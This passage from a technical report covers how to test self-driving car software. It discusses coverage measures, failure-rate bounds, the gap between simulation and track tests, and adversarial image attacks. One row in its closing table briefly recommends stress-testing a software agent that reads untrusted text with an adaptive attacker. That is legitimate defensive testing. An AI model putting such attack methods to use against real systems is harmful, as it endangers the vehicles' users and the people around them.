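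Some failures also went undetected in the simple simulator. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenes that had passed there and reran them in the detailed simulator, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the highway scenario.

### What coverage leaves out

With ten levels each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations, which is the 17-hour search above. Eight parameters give 100 million, or about 190 years of simulation on one computer. Testers therefore cover part of the space and report how much, using one of several measures:

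| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | The share of all combinations of levels that the search tried | Anything between two levels, and parameters nobody listed |
| Pairs | The share of all pairs of levels, such as "dusk" with "wet road", that occurred in some test | Failures that need three conditions at once |
| Discrepancy | How evenly the tests fill the space | Small pockets of failure between the tests |
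| Neuron coverage | The share of a network's neurons that some test activates | Whether the car did anything wrong |
| Operating conditions | The share of approved conditions, such as night or rain, with at least one test | How often each condition occurs, and how hard the test was |
| Failure coverage | The share of known kinds of failure that the search found | Kinds of failure that no search has found |

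Covering all pairs takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. Eight parameters with ten levels each have 2,800 pairs of levels, and each test covers 28 of them, so covering every pair takes at least 100 tests and in practice somewhat more. But 150 such tests would cover at most 15% of the 56,000 combinations of three levels, so they would probably miss a failure that occurs only when dusk, a wet road and an orange vehicle are combined.

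Failure coverage measures the share of known kinds of failure that a method finds. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods they compared and grouped similar ones. Each group needed at least three failures (six for the highway scenario), so a failure that occurred only once could not form its own group. SimFusion found every group in the cut-in scenario, a coverage of 100%, but a kind of failure that all the methods missed would not have lowered that figure.

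They report entropy as well, which measures how evenly the failures are spread over the groups. If $p_i$ is the share of failures in group $i$ and $k$ the number of groups found, a version that runs from 0 to 1 is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose there are ten kinds of failure. One search finds two kinds, 50 times each, so its entropy is 1 and its coverage is 20%. Another finds all ten, but 91 of its 100 failures are of the same kind, so its coverage is 100% and its entropy is only 0.22. An engineer looking for defects would prefer the second search. In the pedestrian scenario, a method that replaced some simulations with predictions had the highest entropy (91%) and the lowest coverage (11%). SimFusion had the lowest entropy (43%) and the highest coverage (94%), so many of its 247 failures are of the same kind.

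None of these measures gives the probability of a failure. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 235 studies, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, that coverage alone cannot support an estimate of performance. The estimate also depends on how often each situation occurs, how the tester sampled the scenes, and how far the simulator departs from reality.

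### When a search finds nothing

If 300 scenes drawn at random all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If 1% of scenes failed, each run would pass with a probability of 0.99, and all 300 would pass with a probability of only $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. For $n$ independent runs without a failure, the bound on the failure rate $p$ is

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

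At 60 seconds each, 300 simulations take five hours. A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate takes ten times as long. If one of the 300 simulations fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the software version tested and to the distribution that produced the scenes. If the scene program never generates fog, 300 passes give no evidence about how the car handles fog. A failure rate of 1% may also be far too high, since a car that met such a scene every day could fail three or four times a year. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing that a car's fatality rate is comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road driving.

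A directed search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because it doesn't draw its scenes independently from that distribution. Suppose the car fails in 5% of scenes, all of them at dusk, and the search begins with a near miss in daylight. It could run 300 simulations of variations on that near miss and find no failures. With 300 randomly sampled scenes, the chance of finding none would be about one in five million. Importance sampling can correct for oversampling dangerous scenes, but only if the tester knows how likely the search was to pick each scene.

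A directed search that finds no violations is some evidence that the system meets its specification, if the tester knows how well the search works. The tester can check the search by planting faults, for example by making the detector ignore orange vehicles or delaying the brakes by half a second. A search that finds 18 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust than one that finds three. The share found doesn't give the system's failure rate, though, and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

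### From the simulator to the road

In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, most simulated failures recurred and most safe scenes stayed safe. These tests are the most direct evidence in this report that a simulated search can predict what a full-size car will do. They also took a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and calibrate the equipment, and another half day for about 25 runs. If all eight stayed throughout, each run took more than two and a half person-hours, including setup.

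The failed scenes produced five violations in eight runs, a rate of 62.5%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 24% to 91%. The equipment also influenced which failures the researchers could replay. They had found another group of failures in simulation, in which the pedestrian started late, but these were harder to stage.

Of the five scenes that had passed in simulation, three were close to failing scenes in the parameter space and two were among other safe ones. The only violation on the track occurred in one of the first three. In simulation, the car had stayed 5.85 metres away in that scene, farther than the 5.45 metres in one of the two supposedly safer scenes, but on the track it came within 1.94 metres. A scene's neighbours may therefore predict a violation better than its own robustness value, although one run isn't enough to establish this.

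Even a small share of such surprises matters, because most scenes pass. In simulation, 98% of scenes were safe. If one in 15 of all safe scenes failed on the track, as in this sample, and 62.5% of the unsafe ones did, the real failure rate would be

$$0.98 \times \frac{1}{15} + 0.02 \times 0.625 \approx 0.078$$

That is almost four times the simulated rate, and 84% of the real failures would occur in scenes that had passed. The true share is probably lower, because three of the five safe scenes were close to unsafe ones. Still, simulation can miss many real failures even when 93% of safe runs stay safe.

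Fremont and colleagues also fed the conditions measured in four track runs back into the simulator. They compared the car's simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. A one-metre difference at a single point counts as 1, as does a one-second delay. The simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4. With a gap that large, meeting a rule with a 2.5-metre threshold in the simulator does not guarantee that the car will meet it on the road.

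To find out where such gaps come from, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small robot car and its simulated copy. Besides a pure simulation and a fully real test, they tried a real car that received only simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which they inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. One driving system was an end-to-end network that used the camera. The other, a modular system, had separate software for perception and planning and used a depth sensor. The table shows how many runs failed:

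| Driving system and course | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

Some failures occurred only in simulation, and some real failures did not occur there. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it passed every real and simulated run on the same course, and the average difference between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The main problem was therefore perception, not the motion of the car.

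The first two steps of compositional falsification don't need pictures, so they may transfer to the road better than the later search for misread pictures. The evidence comes from a handful of runs per condition with a slow indoor car, so a full-size car may have different weak points.

The choice of measurement also affects whether results from simulation carry over to the real system. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tests a car performing manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car swings round to drive forwards. Geometric measures carried over directly, but rates of change had to be divided by speed first. The real car peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. On a curve with a five-metre radius, those speeds give turning rates of 1.1 and 2.6 radians per second, so a limit of 2 would fail the simulated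 car and pass the real one.

In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues separate false alarms, which waste engineers' time, from false confidence, which leaves real failures undetected. More simulations can't cure false confidence, because every run repeats the simulator's errors. If the simulator reproduces only a share $r$ of the scenes that fail in reality, the real failure rate can be as high as

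$$P_{real} \le \frac{P_{sim}}{r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the 1% bound from 300 passing runs becomes 2%. The simulator reproduced none of the modular system's failures on the difficult course, so a bound from simulation would have been useless there.

### The case for undirected attacks

A norm-ball attack avoids many of these difficulties because it requires only the model and some labelled photographs. Suppose a gradient step takes 30 milliseconds and an attack uses 40 steps. Attacking 1,000 photographs then takes 20 minutes, as long as 20 simulations. The simpler gradient-sign attack takes only one step, and when Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the processors of their robot cars, the frame rate barely changed. The photographs can come from real roads, so the result doesn't depend on a renderer. Nobody has to write a specification either, which might omit a hazard.

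A list of component errors also remains useful when the component moves to another system. A supplier may sell the same detector to ten carmakers without knowing how their brakes work. Failing to detect a car at five metres is harmless in a vehicle that relies on radar at short range but may be fatal in one that has only a camera. A directed search in the first vehicle would discard this error, but the supplier's list would include it, and each carmaker could test its effect in their own vehicle.

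Norm balls are also used in formal certificates, which prove that no change within the ball alters the model's answer. An attack that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed such a change. The two-pixel detector from the beginning has the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2$ and gives the picture $(0.5, 0.7)$ a score of 0.3. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $3\varepsilon$, so the answer must stay "car" for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. For neural networks, verification tools can compute similar bounds layer by layer. These bounds are often loose, so a tool may fail to certify a picture even when no attack within the ball can change the model's answer.

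Such a certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. When the car drives ten metres further, the camera records a picture far outside that neighbourhood. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. To establish that the whole car is safe, an engineer would need a perception contract that holds for every picture the car may encounter.

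Security is another reason to use undirected attacks, since an attacker doesn't have to keep to the tester's list of semantic parameters, but that doesn't make the norm-ball attack the right model of the attacker. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the intruder who could alter the camera images could also overwrite the steering commands, which produced a large, steady steering error with almost no computation. A security test should include that option and judge all the options by what the car does.

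Undirected attacks also save less time than they seem to. If an attack produces 1,000 misread pictures, finding out which of them endanger the car takes another 1,000 simulations, or 17 hours. The stop-sign tests showed that success against a detector can be a poor predictor of what the car does. The simulations are therefore needed to decide whether a car is safe, though not to compare two detectors.

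It is still unclear whether directed search saves resources overall. Seshia and colleagues (2020) claim that it does, citing earlier work on error-tolerant hardware, but they don't measure any savings and leave the trade-off to future research. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of hours on the same car, including time spent on the simulator and specification, and count the distinct system-level violations each one finds.

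### Dividing the budget

A team with 1,000 simulations could use 600 for directed search and 100 to repeat failures and near misses, since the same scene can turn out differently each time. The remaining 300 should be random scenes, run after the last repair. If the car passes all of them, the team has its 1% bound. If the car fails one and the team repairs it again, the team needs 300 new random scenes. These proportions are a starting point, and a team that needs a tighter bound has to reserve more simulations for random sampling.

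For the track, the team could choose some simulated failures, some safe scenes close to them, and some scenes the system passed comfortably. Without the last group, the team could not find out whether comfortable passes in simulation were misleading. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies and found no fixed sequence of tests. The companies use simulation for hazardous scenes and for large numbers of scenes, and real hardware where delays or sensor effects matter. Engineers sometimes return to simulation after a road test. Deciding when there is enough evidence remained one of the main unsolved problems.

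The choice of search depends on what the tester has to find out:

| Situation | Suitable search | What it will not show |
|---|---|---|
| A model without a system yet, or one sold for many systems | Norm-ball attacks, with certificates for small changes | Which errors cause harm |
| An attacker inside the car's software | Norm-ball attacks, replaced images and altered commands, all tested in the closed loop | Failures in ordinary traffic |
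| An attacker who can place printed objects by the road | Patches optimised for the distances at which the car must react, then replayed in the whole system | Attacks with other objects or on other sensors |
| A complete system with slow simulations and a doubtful detector | The region of uncertainty first, then detector queries, then a few simulations | Planning failures and some intermittent errors |
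| One violation needed quickly, with few parameters | Bayesian optimisation or the cross-entropy method | How many kinds of failure exist |
| Many different failures needed for a repair | Random or Halton sampling if failures are common, a diffusion-based sampler if they are rare | How often failures occur in traffic, unless the random scenes follow real traffic |
| A failure rate needed | Random sampling, or importance sampling if failures are rare | Failures in conditions the distribution omits |
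| A software agent that reads untrusted text | An attacker that learns from failed attempts, with checks on the files and settings the agent can change | Damage that the checks don't cover |
| A decision about a real vehicle | Track tests of simulated failures, their safe neighbours and comfortable passes | Rare failures, because the runs are too few |
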